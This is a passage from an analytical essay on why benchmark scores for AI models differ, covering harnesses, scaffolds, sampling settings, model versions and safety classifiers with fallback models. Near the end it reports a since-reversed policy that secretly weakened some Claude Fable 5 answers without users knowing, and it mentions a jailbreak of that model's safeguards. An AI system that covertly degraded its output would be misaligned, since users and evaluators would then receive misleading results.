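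These interviews were about social impacts such as bias, privacy and energy use, where a company may prefer to publish nothing. They suggest why a developer might leave out an unflattering benchmark, but they give only indirect evidence about missing test settings, because companies want people to see their benchmark scores.

Habit and the lack of a standard format probably account for much of the failure to report settings. Effort doesn't fully explain it, since stating the temperature takes one number, and neither does self-interest, since third parties with nothing to gain from a high score also leave most of the fields blank. Self-interest more plausibly explains which benchmarks and comparisons a company chooses to publish.

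### What reporting standards would fix

Published scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B on the knowledge test MMLU include both 63.7 and 48.8 because different evaluation harnesses produced them. The *Every Eval Ever* schema would make some disagreements like this easier to explain, since both scores stay in the repository and each record can name its harness.

The optional files with answers to each question would help even more to tell a real gap from noise. With such files from Meta and Epoch AI, anyone could run the paired test on Llama 4 Maverick's GPQA Diamond scores.

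*Evaluation Cards* adds warnings to these records. It shows which settings are missing, who reported each score and whether different parties' scores diverge. It also traces each score to the exact benchmark, subset and metric, so that readers don't mistake two scores with the same label for the same measurement.

Türkoğlu proposes rules for developers' reports. Developers should rerun comparison models under one setup and say which scores they copied. They should also report more than one run or state that there was only one, make the model available for outside evaluation, and report the results of any such evaluation. Labelling copied scores takes almost no effort and would resolve much of the confusion over rivals' scores.

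None of these standards can force a developer to take part. The *Every Eval Ever* schema accepts incomplete records, because otherwise it would have to exclude most existing results. A complete record can also describe a poor evaluation, and *Evaluation Cards* warns that companies may present good paperwork as proof of good testing. Türkoğlu has no evidence yet that the proposed rules would improve reports. A company that follows them may even be at a disadvantage, since a result labelled "single run" looks weaker than a rival's unlabelled result.

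## Whether both parties ran the same test

Two parties can give the same model the same questions and still run different tests, because their prompts, sampling settings, scaffolds, computing environments and scoring rules may differ. On a simple benchmark like GPQA Diamond, these choices usually change a modern model's score by a few points at most. On agentic benchmarks, they can affect the score about as much as the choice of model does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an extreme case, in which the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

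### Prompts and sampling settings

Epoch AI compared four software libraries, each with its own prompt for GPQA Diamond: OpenAI's simple-evals, OpenAI's gpt-oss script, openbench from the chip company Groq, and the evaluation harness from the nonprofit research lab EleutherAI. The openbench prompt is the simple-evals prompt without the instruction to think step by step. EleutherAI's prompt includes that instruction but doesn't tell the model how to format its answer. Openbench and simple-evals have the same default temperature, while EleutherAI's harness defaults to 0.

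Even a single evaluation library may give models different system messages, which are standing instructions that come before the question. In simple-evals, GPT-4.1 gets "You are a helpful assistant", Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets a much longer message, and reasoning models get none. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) used standardized prompts to check developers' own MMLU scores, but made an exception for Claude.

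Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures to see how much these choices matter. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. For a score of 77% on 198 questions, the standard error is 3.0 points, so the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 4.2 points. A paired test would be more sensitive. However, Epoch AI saw similar variation when it repeated a single implementation, which is better evidence that the prompts weren't responsible. An effect of a point or two is still possible.

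Agents' scores vary between runs even at a temperature of 0, when the model always picks the likeliest next word. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems from three models in two scaffolds. At temperature 0, the standard deviation between runs was still more than 1.5 points. A single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. An evaluator who finds a three-point gap should therefore repeat the run before looking for a cause in the settings. The two parties also have to match the amount of text the model may generate and any use of majority voting.

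### Three ways to score LLaMA on MMLU

Prompts and scoring rules mattered more for older models. Users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to differences between three implementations of the benchmark.

The original code compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and counts the most likely letter as its answer. It ignores all other words, even if the model gives one of them a higher probability. Stanford's HELM requires the model to produce the correct letter as text, so an unrelated word counts as a wrong answer. The January 2023 version of EleutherAI's harness compares the probabilities of the four complete answers, each consisting of a letter and the text after it.

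| Model | Original code (%) | HELM (%) | EleutherAI's harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The prompts also differed slightly, and Hugging Face didn't test the two causes separately. However, the original code and HELM gave scores within 2.4 points of each other on all eight models Hugging Face tested, despite differences in wording and scoring. Comparing complete answers is therefore more likely to have caused most of the gap.

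No fixed correction could convert one column into another. With EleutherAI's harness, LLaMA 65B loses about 15 points, Falcon 40B loses three, and GPT-NeoX gains seven, which moves Falcon 40B from third place to first. Contributors later changed the harness to match the original code. The same cause is less likely to produce such a large gap today because modern models usually write out their answers. Epoch AI also finds that the prompt typically has little effect on reasoning models on simple benchmarks.

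### Scaffolds and tools

The choice of scaffold has a large effect on scores. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changes the SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. If these are percentage points, GPT-5 solved about 55 more of the 500 problems with its best scaffold than with its worst, far more than sampling noise would explain. Epoch AI concludes that the scaffold affects performance as much as the model's capabilities do.

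Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked for the same effect across several benchmarks, using data from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). HAL records accuracy and cost for 18 models on tasks such as programming, web browsing and scientific work. It typically runs each model in a general-purpose scaffold and in one built for each benchmark. In the general-purpose scaffold, the model takes every action by writing Python code.

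The researchers first predicted a model's accuracy from only the benchmark and the cost of the run, which explained about half of the variance (adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the model did. In the most extreme cases, switching scaffolds gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The researchers estimate that AI progress usually cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so such a switch would be worth roughly two years of progress.

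This method probably favours scaffolds, though. Most scaffolds in the data appear on only one benchmark, so the regression can fit each one's effect to that benchmark, while it has to give a model the same effect on every benchmark. With a wider range of models in the sample, differences between models would explain more variance. Gundlach and colleagues note that the scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline that didn't let the model use tools. Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data analysis under their guidance, so it was not a fully independent check.

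A scaffold can help one model and hurt another. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialized scaffold made models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants, it improved some models and made others worse. Model rankings stayed largely the same on SciCode but changed substantially on most of the benchmarks. A developer and an independent evaluator using different scaffolds can therefore disagree about which of two models is better without either making a mistake.

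An evaluator can check whether the scaffold explains a gap between its score and the developer's by running the developer's own scaffold. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes such a test on the programming benchmark that OpenAI recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. CAIS reproduced OpenAI's reported GPT-5.4 results using OpenAI's own agent, Codex CLI. If a model matches the reported score in the developer's scaffold but scores lower in another, the scaffold is the most likely explanation.

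### The execution environment

On programming benchmarks, an agent usually works in a container, an isolated software environment with its own files and resource limits. Containers are hard to build and maintain, and some tasks may not run at all. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure difficulties.

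Suppose a model solves 70% of those 477 problems. Its score on all 500 would be 66.8% if it failed the other 23 and 71.4% if it solved them all. Epoch AI itself leaves out 16 problems, which could change a score by at most 3.2 points. The real effect is probably much smaller, because models had solved 11 of the 16 in earlier runs.

Memory limits can also change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began with a mismatch between the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores and those on the official leaderboard. The benchmark's makers recommend an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut down any container that exceeded the recommendation, even for a moment, while the service behind the official leaderboard tolerated temporary overruns.

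Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, keeping the Claude model, harness and tasks the same. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under strict enforcement to 0.5% without a limit, and the score rose by 6 points (p < 0.01).

Most of the increase in the score came from extra memory letting agents use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages, and not from fewer containers crashing. Tripling the recommended resources cut errors from 5.8% to 2.1% but did not significantly change the score (p = 0.40), because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely reduced errors by only another 1.6 points, yet the score rose by almost four.

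In one statistics task, some models start by installing the standard Python data tools. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before these models have written any of their solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. A generous limit therefore makes the task easier, and it helps some models more than others.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard differences of less than three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. It tested this effect rigorously only on its own models, but other companies' agents can run out of memory too.

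Outside evaluators have less control over some of these conditions. Anthropic has noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, although it hasn't measured the effect. Unlike a developer, an outside evaluator usually can't reserve hardware for its tests.

### Scoring

Two parties may also score the same output differently. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, uses a second language model to judge the answers, and tau-bench uses one to play the user whom the agent must help. Epoch AI warns that the choice of this second model can change the score substantially, so both parties need to use the same one.

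The automated tests in programming benchmarks normally give both parties the same verdict on the same code, but that verdict may be wrong. VentureBeat reported that the company Datacurve found incorrect verdicts on about a third of the SWE-Bench Pro attempts it reviewed. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, so it has an interest in finding fault with SWE-Bench Pro.

METR (2026) had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written patches, and found that many patches that pass the tests would not be merged. The maintainers' judgements were noisy, since they accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged.

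Faulty tests make a score less meaningful, but they can't explain a gap between a developer's score and an evaluator's unless the evaluator corrected the tests after the developer ran them.

### Uniform setup and best setup

Evaluators choose different setups partly because they want to measure different things. Let s(m, h) be the average score of model m with harness h. There are two quantities an evaluator may want:

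uniform-setup score of m = s(m, h₀), with the same harness h₀ for every model

best-setup score of m = the highest s(m, h) among all the harnesses tried

The uniform-setup score allows a comparison between models. The best-setup score is a lower-bound estimate of a model's capability, since someone may later find a better harness. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to assess the limits of current AI. Gundlach and colleagues recommend that users who want to know how models will perform in practice test them in the scaffold they will actually use.

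Many independent leaderboards test models in a nearly uniform setup. On an archived programming leaderboard from Vals AI, nearly every model ran in mini-SWE-agent, with a few exceptions such as Composer 2.5, which ran in Cursor's own agent. Developers have more reason to look for the best setup, at least for their own models. A gap between a developer's score and an independent one may reflect only this difference in setup.

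A best-setup score can also be too high because of luck. Suppose an evaluator tries six equally good harnesses once each, and the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points. On average, the highest of the six scores will be about 1.9 points above the true value (1.27 × 1.5). The evaluator can remove this bias by running the highest-scoring harness again and reporting only the new result.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

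ARC-AGI-3, a version of ARC Prize's benchmark released in March 2026, consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the score depends on how efficiently the player does this. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model needs a actions, then:

level score = (h / a)²

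A cap limits the credit for beating the human baseline. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A harness that makes a model forget what it has learned therefore sharply lowers the model's score, because the model wastes actions learning it again.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

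OpenAI wrote a version that kept the reasoning and used compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol generated about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with an official 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two scores come from different harnesses, and also from different games, because ARC Prize uses a hidden set for its official scores. We can't easily adjust for the games either, because ARC Prize described the public games as easier than the hidden ones in its March paper but describes them as harder in its current testing policy.

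By the time OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize had a second harness with features like these, called the Provider Adapter. It tested Astra with both harnesses on its semi-private set, the hidden games it uses for commercial models. It also varied the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Gap (points) |
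|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The Standard harness preserved only the visible notes Astra wrote from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning and compacted long conversations. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when the reasoning effort was set to none.

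The two headline scores come from different effort settings, max for 62.7% and high for 99.9%, but the gap is at least 35.9 points at matching settings. The semi-private set had 55 games at launch, which gives the 62.7% a standard error of at most 6.5 points, so luck can't account for the gap. Extra spending can't account for it either, because at max effort the Provider Adapter run cost less than the Standard run ($17,332 versus $26,098).

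OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% in its launch post, and news outlets compared it with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. The right score for comparison with earlier models is 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol's. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made the wrong comparison.

The 99.9% is the better estimate of what Astra can do, since Astra solved hidden games using features that any developer can turn on in OpenAI's API. But it doesn't show that Astra is 70 points better than Opus 5, because Opus 5's 30.2% wasn't measured with its best setup. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level. TNW doesn't say which games Nvidia used or how closely it tailored the harness to them. If the result holds on hidden games, two models that are more than 30 points apart with the Standard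 harness can both finish every level with their best harnesses.

### Tuning to the model or to the test

The main objection to best-setup scores is that tuning a harness can overfit the test, raising the score without improving performance on other tasks. In its March paper, ARC Prize gives the extreme example of a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. For this reason, ARC Prize originally refused to use any special harness for official scores. In its prompt, it told the model only that it was playing a game, that it should try to win, and how to format its reply.

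ARC Prize also hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested these harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both with and without one. The paper concludes that performance on games the researchers had seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones. But neither TR87 nor BP35 was one of the three games, so the benefits carried over to some unseen games but not others.

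High scores on public games are weak evidence. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results for coding agents on the 25 public games, but says they show only that the public set is saturated. Two of the models it tested were released after the games became public and may have been trained on them.

OpenAI replies that a uniform harness isn't neutral. The company trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, so a harness that discards the reasoning tests them under conditions they weren't built for. Other developers may have a similar complaint. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust each to suit the other. They can't show that this has happened, but Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one of their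 benchmarks.

A harness that helps one model may do nothing for another. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), models built their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, and the researchers then swapped some of them between models. Harnesses built by the model Sol didn't help Terra or Luna, which were limited by their playing ability. When Sol played with harnesses built by Sonnet, it scored close to zero. The study had only three runs per condition and used public games, so it can't measure exactly how much of a score comes from the harness.

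François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, makes a distinction that answers much of the objection. According to The Decoder, he rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general API settings that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to every customer. The Provider Adapter seems to meet these conditions, and its gains held up on hidden games. However, OpenAI identified the settings by studying Sol's failures on ARC-AGI-3, so the choice wasn't completely independent of the benchmark.

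Chollet's rule still leaves what he calls "a potential parity issue" because companies offer different settings. He considers this acceptable if the evaluator clearly reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now labels each ARC-AGI-3 result with the harness used and reports the two kinds separately.

The boundary between model and harness will probably keep moving. ARC Prize notes in its March paper that step-by-step reasoning began as an outside technique applied to GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1 model, and it expects other general harness ideas to follow the same path. Once a developer builds a feature like compaction into the model's API and no longer lets customers turn it off, every evaluator's "uniform" setup will include it.

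## Whether both parties tested the same model

Two parties can use identical prompts, harnesses and scoring rules and still get different scores because they tested different models. Two models can share a name, as Anthropic's two releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Developers also publish scores for versions they never release, and they may offer the same trained parameters, or weights, with different safeguards. Two such systems may or may not count as the same model, depending on whether "model" means the weights, the name customers use in the developer's API, or the whole product.

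### OpenAI's o3 before and after release

In December 2024, OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test a new system on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of its puzzle benchmark. ARC Prize called the system o3 in the title of *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. In April 2025, OpenAI released a model with that name. ARC Prize tested the released model on the benchmark's semi-private set of 100 puzzles and now calls the December system "o3-preview".

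| System | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview | High compute | 88 |
| o3-preview | Low compute | 76 |
| Released o3 | Medium reasoning effort | 53 |
| Released o3 | Low reasoning effort | 41 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the drop from 76% to 53%. The standard error of that 23-point difference is about 6.6 points, even if we ignore that both systems faced the same puzzles. Seven unanswered puzzles were counted as failures in the 53% score, but solving all seven would have raised it only to 60%.

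ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The released model could process images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It also had less computation available for each question. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, presumably from the public part, but didn't train the released model on it directly. Because the models differed in all these ways at once, their scores can't show how much each difference mattered.

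The preview gained 12 points when ARC Prize lifted the compute limit and let it use roughly 172 times as much computation, so computation by itself had some effect. The software developer Willison (2024) noted on his blog that even the low-compute setting cost $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each.

ARC Prize also tested the released o3 at high reasoning effort, but it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, close to the preview's scores, but the answers that came back first were more often correct, so the 37 were probably easier than the rest. With about 30 correct answers and 63 puzzles unanswered, its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

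Nothing suggests that the December scores were wrong. An independent evaluator measured them, but no outsider can reproduce them because OpenAI doesn't offer the system it tested. The change of model also complicates OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3. Launch documents sometimes contain a milder version of this problem. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes scores for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 that came from a "near-final snapshot".

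### Meta's leaderboard version of Llama 4 Maverick

LMArena is a leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into ratings, using a scale borrowed from chess:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it cited a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, in launch text that Willison reproduced. This version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. The Decoder (2025) reported that the downloadable version ranked 32nd on April 12.

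A difference of thirty places may overstate the gap in performance. A 35-point lead on this scale means winning about 55% of comparisons, and many models can fit into a gap that small. The Decoder cautioned that score differences on the leaderboard were often marginal and that even the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, anyone who downloaded Maverick expecting the second-ranked chat model got a different model.

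LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable version to its leaderboard, and updated its policies. The Decoder found that the experimental model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters.

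According to AINews, Meta said in its defence that it often experiments with variants, and that this one was a "chat optimized version" that also did well on LMArena. Meta did use the word "experimental" in the announcement, but it offered the 1417 rating as evidence of Maverick's "performance to cost ratio", combining the released model's cost with the score of a variant that customers couldn't use.

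The 1417 rating was also independent, because LMArena collected the votes and calculated it. But this didn't help readers, since Meta had chosen which variant to submit.

### Claude Fable 5 and its safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched two models with the same weights. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of partners. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, separate AI systems that check whether requests involve cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model.

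When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Flagged API requests get a refusal by default, but customers can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer. Evaluators call this substitution a fallback.

An evaluator can therefore calculate three different scores. Let f be the share of tasks that the classifiers flag, a the accuracy of Fable 5 on the other tasks, and b the accuracy of Opus 4.8 on the flagged ones:

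score with fallback = (1 − f)a + fb

score with refusals counted as failures = (1 − f)a

score on unflagged tasks only = a

Vals AI's tests on GPQA Diamond gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% with fallback and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The difference of 37.6 points is fb, the part of the score that came from Opus 4.8's answers. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers in a score published under Fable 5's name.

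The same two figures imply that f is at least 37.6%, because Opus 4.8 answered that share of the questions correctly, and at most 44.4%, because Fable 5 itself answered the other 55.6% correctly. Fable 5's accuracy on unflagged questions was therefore between 89% and 100%.

Anthropic reports a GPQA Diamond score of 94.1%, but only for Mythos 5. Vals AI's score of 93.18% is less than one point lower, but the two scores come from the same weights for only about 60% of the questions, so the small gap does not show that Vals AI reproduced Anthropic's result.

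#### How evaluators handled the fallbacks

Anthropic says fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions involve a fallback. Benchmarks contain far more of the topics that the classifiers watch for:

| Benchmark | Evaluator | Share of tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | Artificial Analysis | 2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | Artificial Analysis | 9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Anthropic | 20.9% |
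| Agents' Last Exam (long agentic tasks) | The benchmark's evaluators | about 35% |
| GPQA Diamond | Vals AI | 38–44% (calculated above) |

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its launch and counted fallback answers from Opus 4.8 as part of the score. Scored this way, Fable 5 ranked first on the Intelligence Index, with 64.9. Vals AI also ran the model with fallback, and its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) names the benchmarks most affected. Vals AI published a second set of scores that counted refusals as failures. Its overall index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, despite a steep drop on GPQA Diamond.

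Agents' Last Exam reports separate results for the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With the tasks that Opus 4.8 had worked on included, the scores were 22.0% and 24.0%. Separating the tasks gives a cleaner measurement of Fable 5, but the classifiers don't flag tasks at random, so its score on unflagged tasks is comparable only with another model's score on the same tasks.

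The model can also change partway through a long task. The biology software company LatchBio tested Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, and found that on most of its benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median case, the model had already run four commands. If a fallback model then finishes the task, the result doesn't measure either model alone.

ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic keeps all of the model's prompts and answers for 30 days to detect misuse. ARC Prize requires companies to keep no data from its tests.

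A difference in test setup, rather than safeguards, probably accounts for most of the gap on Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 at 53%, six points below the 59.0% Anthropic reported for Mythos 5 without tools. Anthropic's scores for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 are 9.2 points apart, so safeguards that send a typical 9% of the questions to Opus 4.8 should lower the score by less than one point. Artificial Analysis also scored Opus 4.8 about four points lower than Anthropic did.

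#### Scores with and without the safeguards

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* argues that testing the model either with or without the classifiers doesn't settle how capable it is, because the public can't use the version without them and Anthropic can change the version with them at any time.

Anthropic changed the classifiers within a month. The US government placed export controls on both models on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access. According to the law firm Steptoe, the order was based on a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return on July 1 with an additional cybersecurity classifier.

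Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5 now scores 54.8% on APEX-SWE, the company's programming benchmark, about 10 points lower than in June. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which flags more harmless coding requests and sends them to Opus 4.8, which scores 45.3% on the benchmark. If few tasks went to Opus 4.8 in June and the flagged tasks were of typical difficulty, about half of all tasks would now have to go to Opus 4.8 to produce a drop this large. Scores hardly changed on Mercor's tests of other professional work.

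Anthropic's apps send flagged requests to the most recent Claude Opus model, so releasing a better Opus can also raise Fable 5's score with fallback, even if Fable 5 stays the same.

On benchmarks that rarely trigger the classifiers, a score without safeguards is close to what customers get. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Anthropic reports 95.5% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Fable 5. The score without safeguards is also the relevant one for judging how dangerous the weights would be if someone stole them.

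#### Safeguards that leave no trace

Evaluators could correct for these fallbacks because Anthropic's systems recorded them. The company's original safeguard against helping competitors develop advanced language models left no such record. According to the first version of the system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Fable 5 would keep answering but less effectively, and this would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic could weaken the answers by editing the prompt, by shifting the model's internal activity with steering vectors, or by fine-tuning a small number of parameters.

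Anthropic estimated that deliberately weakening some of the model's answers would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Few questions on GPQA Diamond would have triggered this, but a benchmark of AI research tasks might have. An evaluator would then have recorded the weakened answers as the model's best work, with no way to find and remove them.

Researchers objected strongly, and one critic called the policy "secret sabotage". The day after the launch, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had apologized and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests of this kind now go to an Opus model too.

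### What outsiders can check about Mythos 5

At launch, Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to partners in its cybersecurity programme and planned to add selected biology researchers. METR and the UK AI Security Institute tested it for dangerous capabilities by arrangement with Anthropic, but public evaluators such as Vals AI couldn't check the scores in the launch table.

Outside evaluators can check some of Anthropic's Mythos 5 scores indirectly by testing Fable 5. Because the two models have the same weights, their scores should match on benchmarks where the classifiers rarely interfere. Vals AI measured Fable 5 at 95.00% on SWE-bench Verified, which supports Anthropic's 95.5% for Mythos 5. The standard error is about one point, so this check could catch only a large overstatement. It also relies on Anthropic's claim that the weights are the same.

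The indirect check doesn't work on tasks that the safeguards block. On ProgramBench, for example, a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled version. Anthropic reports scores of 84–93% for Mythos 5 but no score for Fable 5, because the cybersecurity classifiers block the task. Only someone with access to Mythos 5 can check that result.

Limited access also makes it harder to know where a score came from. For example, OpenAI reported 84.3% for Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the same score Anthropic reported for Fable 5. This may be a coincidence, or OpenAI may have put a Fable 5 score under the wrong name. If the score was mislabeled, the 3.7-point gap between the two companies' figures for Mythos 5 reflects Fable 5's safeguards and can't be used to judge how well OpenAI ran the test.

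If a developer never releases a model in any form, outsiders may have no related version to test. An evaluator can run the model while the developer allows access, as ARC Prize did with o3-preview. Other people can inspect any answers the developer publishes and verify that a proof is valid or that a program works, but they can't verify how many failed attempts the developer left out.

### Weights, API names and products

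Each definition of "the same model" gives different answers for these cases:

| Pair of systems | Same weights? | Same API name? | Same product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview and released o3 | No | No | No |
| Experimental and released Maverick | No | No | No |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Fable 5 in June and in July | Apparently | Apparently | No |

Identical weights can produce very different scores. For example, o3-preview gained 12 points from extra computation, and Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond depends mostly on how the evaluator treats refusals. Faults in an API provider's servers can also change the answers. One reason to identify a model by its weights is that they contain what it has learned. Anyone can check that two copies of an open-weight model are identical, but outsiders can't inspect a closed model's weights.

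An API name is easier to check because it is what the evaluator types to reach the model. If the name includes a date, it usually identifies one fixed version, so citing it would have prevented the confusion over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Anthropic's API name for Fable 5, "claude-fable-5", has no date, so a score labelled only with that name could come from before or after the July change. Even a dated name might not show which, since Anthropic can change the classifiers without changing the model behind them. A precise name, such as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" for Meta's variant, is also little use if nobody can reach the model.

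Defining the model as the whole product makes sense for customers, who care how much of a model's capability they receive. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* urges evaluators to measure this. But Fable 5 is more than one product, because the same question can get an answer from Opus 4.8 in the app and a refusal in the API. Companies also update their products so often that almost no score would count as reproduced if every update counted as a new model.

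The best definition of "the same model" depends on what the score is for. A customer needs a recent score for the product with its safeguards on. Someone checking a developer's claim needs to use the same weights, amount of computation and safeguards as the developer. If only the safeguards differ, the scores can't differ by more percentage points than the percentage of tasks flagged. Safeguards can therefore account for a difference of at most nine points between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Humanity's Last Exam. On GPQA Diamond the limit is about 40 points, so comparing their scores there reveals very little.

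Evaluators have started to publish the details readers need to tell whether two scores come from the same model. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* includes the reasoning effort and fallback setting in the model's name, "Claude Fable 5.1 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Default Fallback)". Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of 85.02% with fallback and 79.03% with fallbacks counted as failures. It also reports that 23 of 267 attempts used a fallback model. By these figures, 227 attempts succeeded, 16 of them with help from a fallback model.

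## How the API provider changes a score

A model's score can also depend on whose servers run it, especially if the model is open-weight. The weights are free to download, but running a large model takes expensive hardware. Artificial Analysis uses eight Nvidia B200 processors for each model it hosts itself, according to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*. Evaluators therefore often pay an API provider to run the model, or use an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers.

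The developer usually offers its own API, which is the obvious place to check the developer's claims. But Epoch AI notes that developers' services often have weaker data security guarantees than third parties' services. An evaluator with a private benchmark may therefore use a third party to keep the questions from leaking, and then has to rely on that third party to run the model correctly.

### Epoch AI's provider experiment

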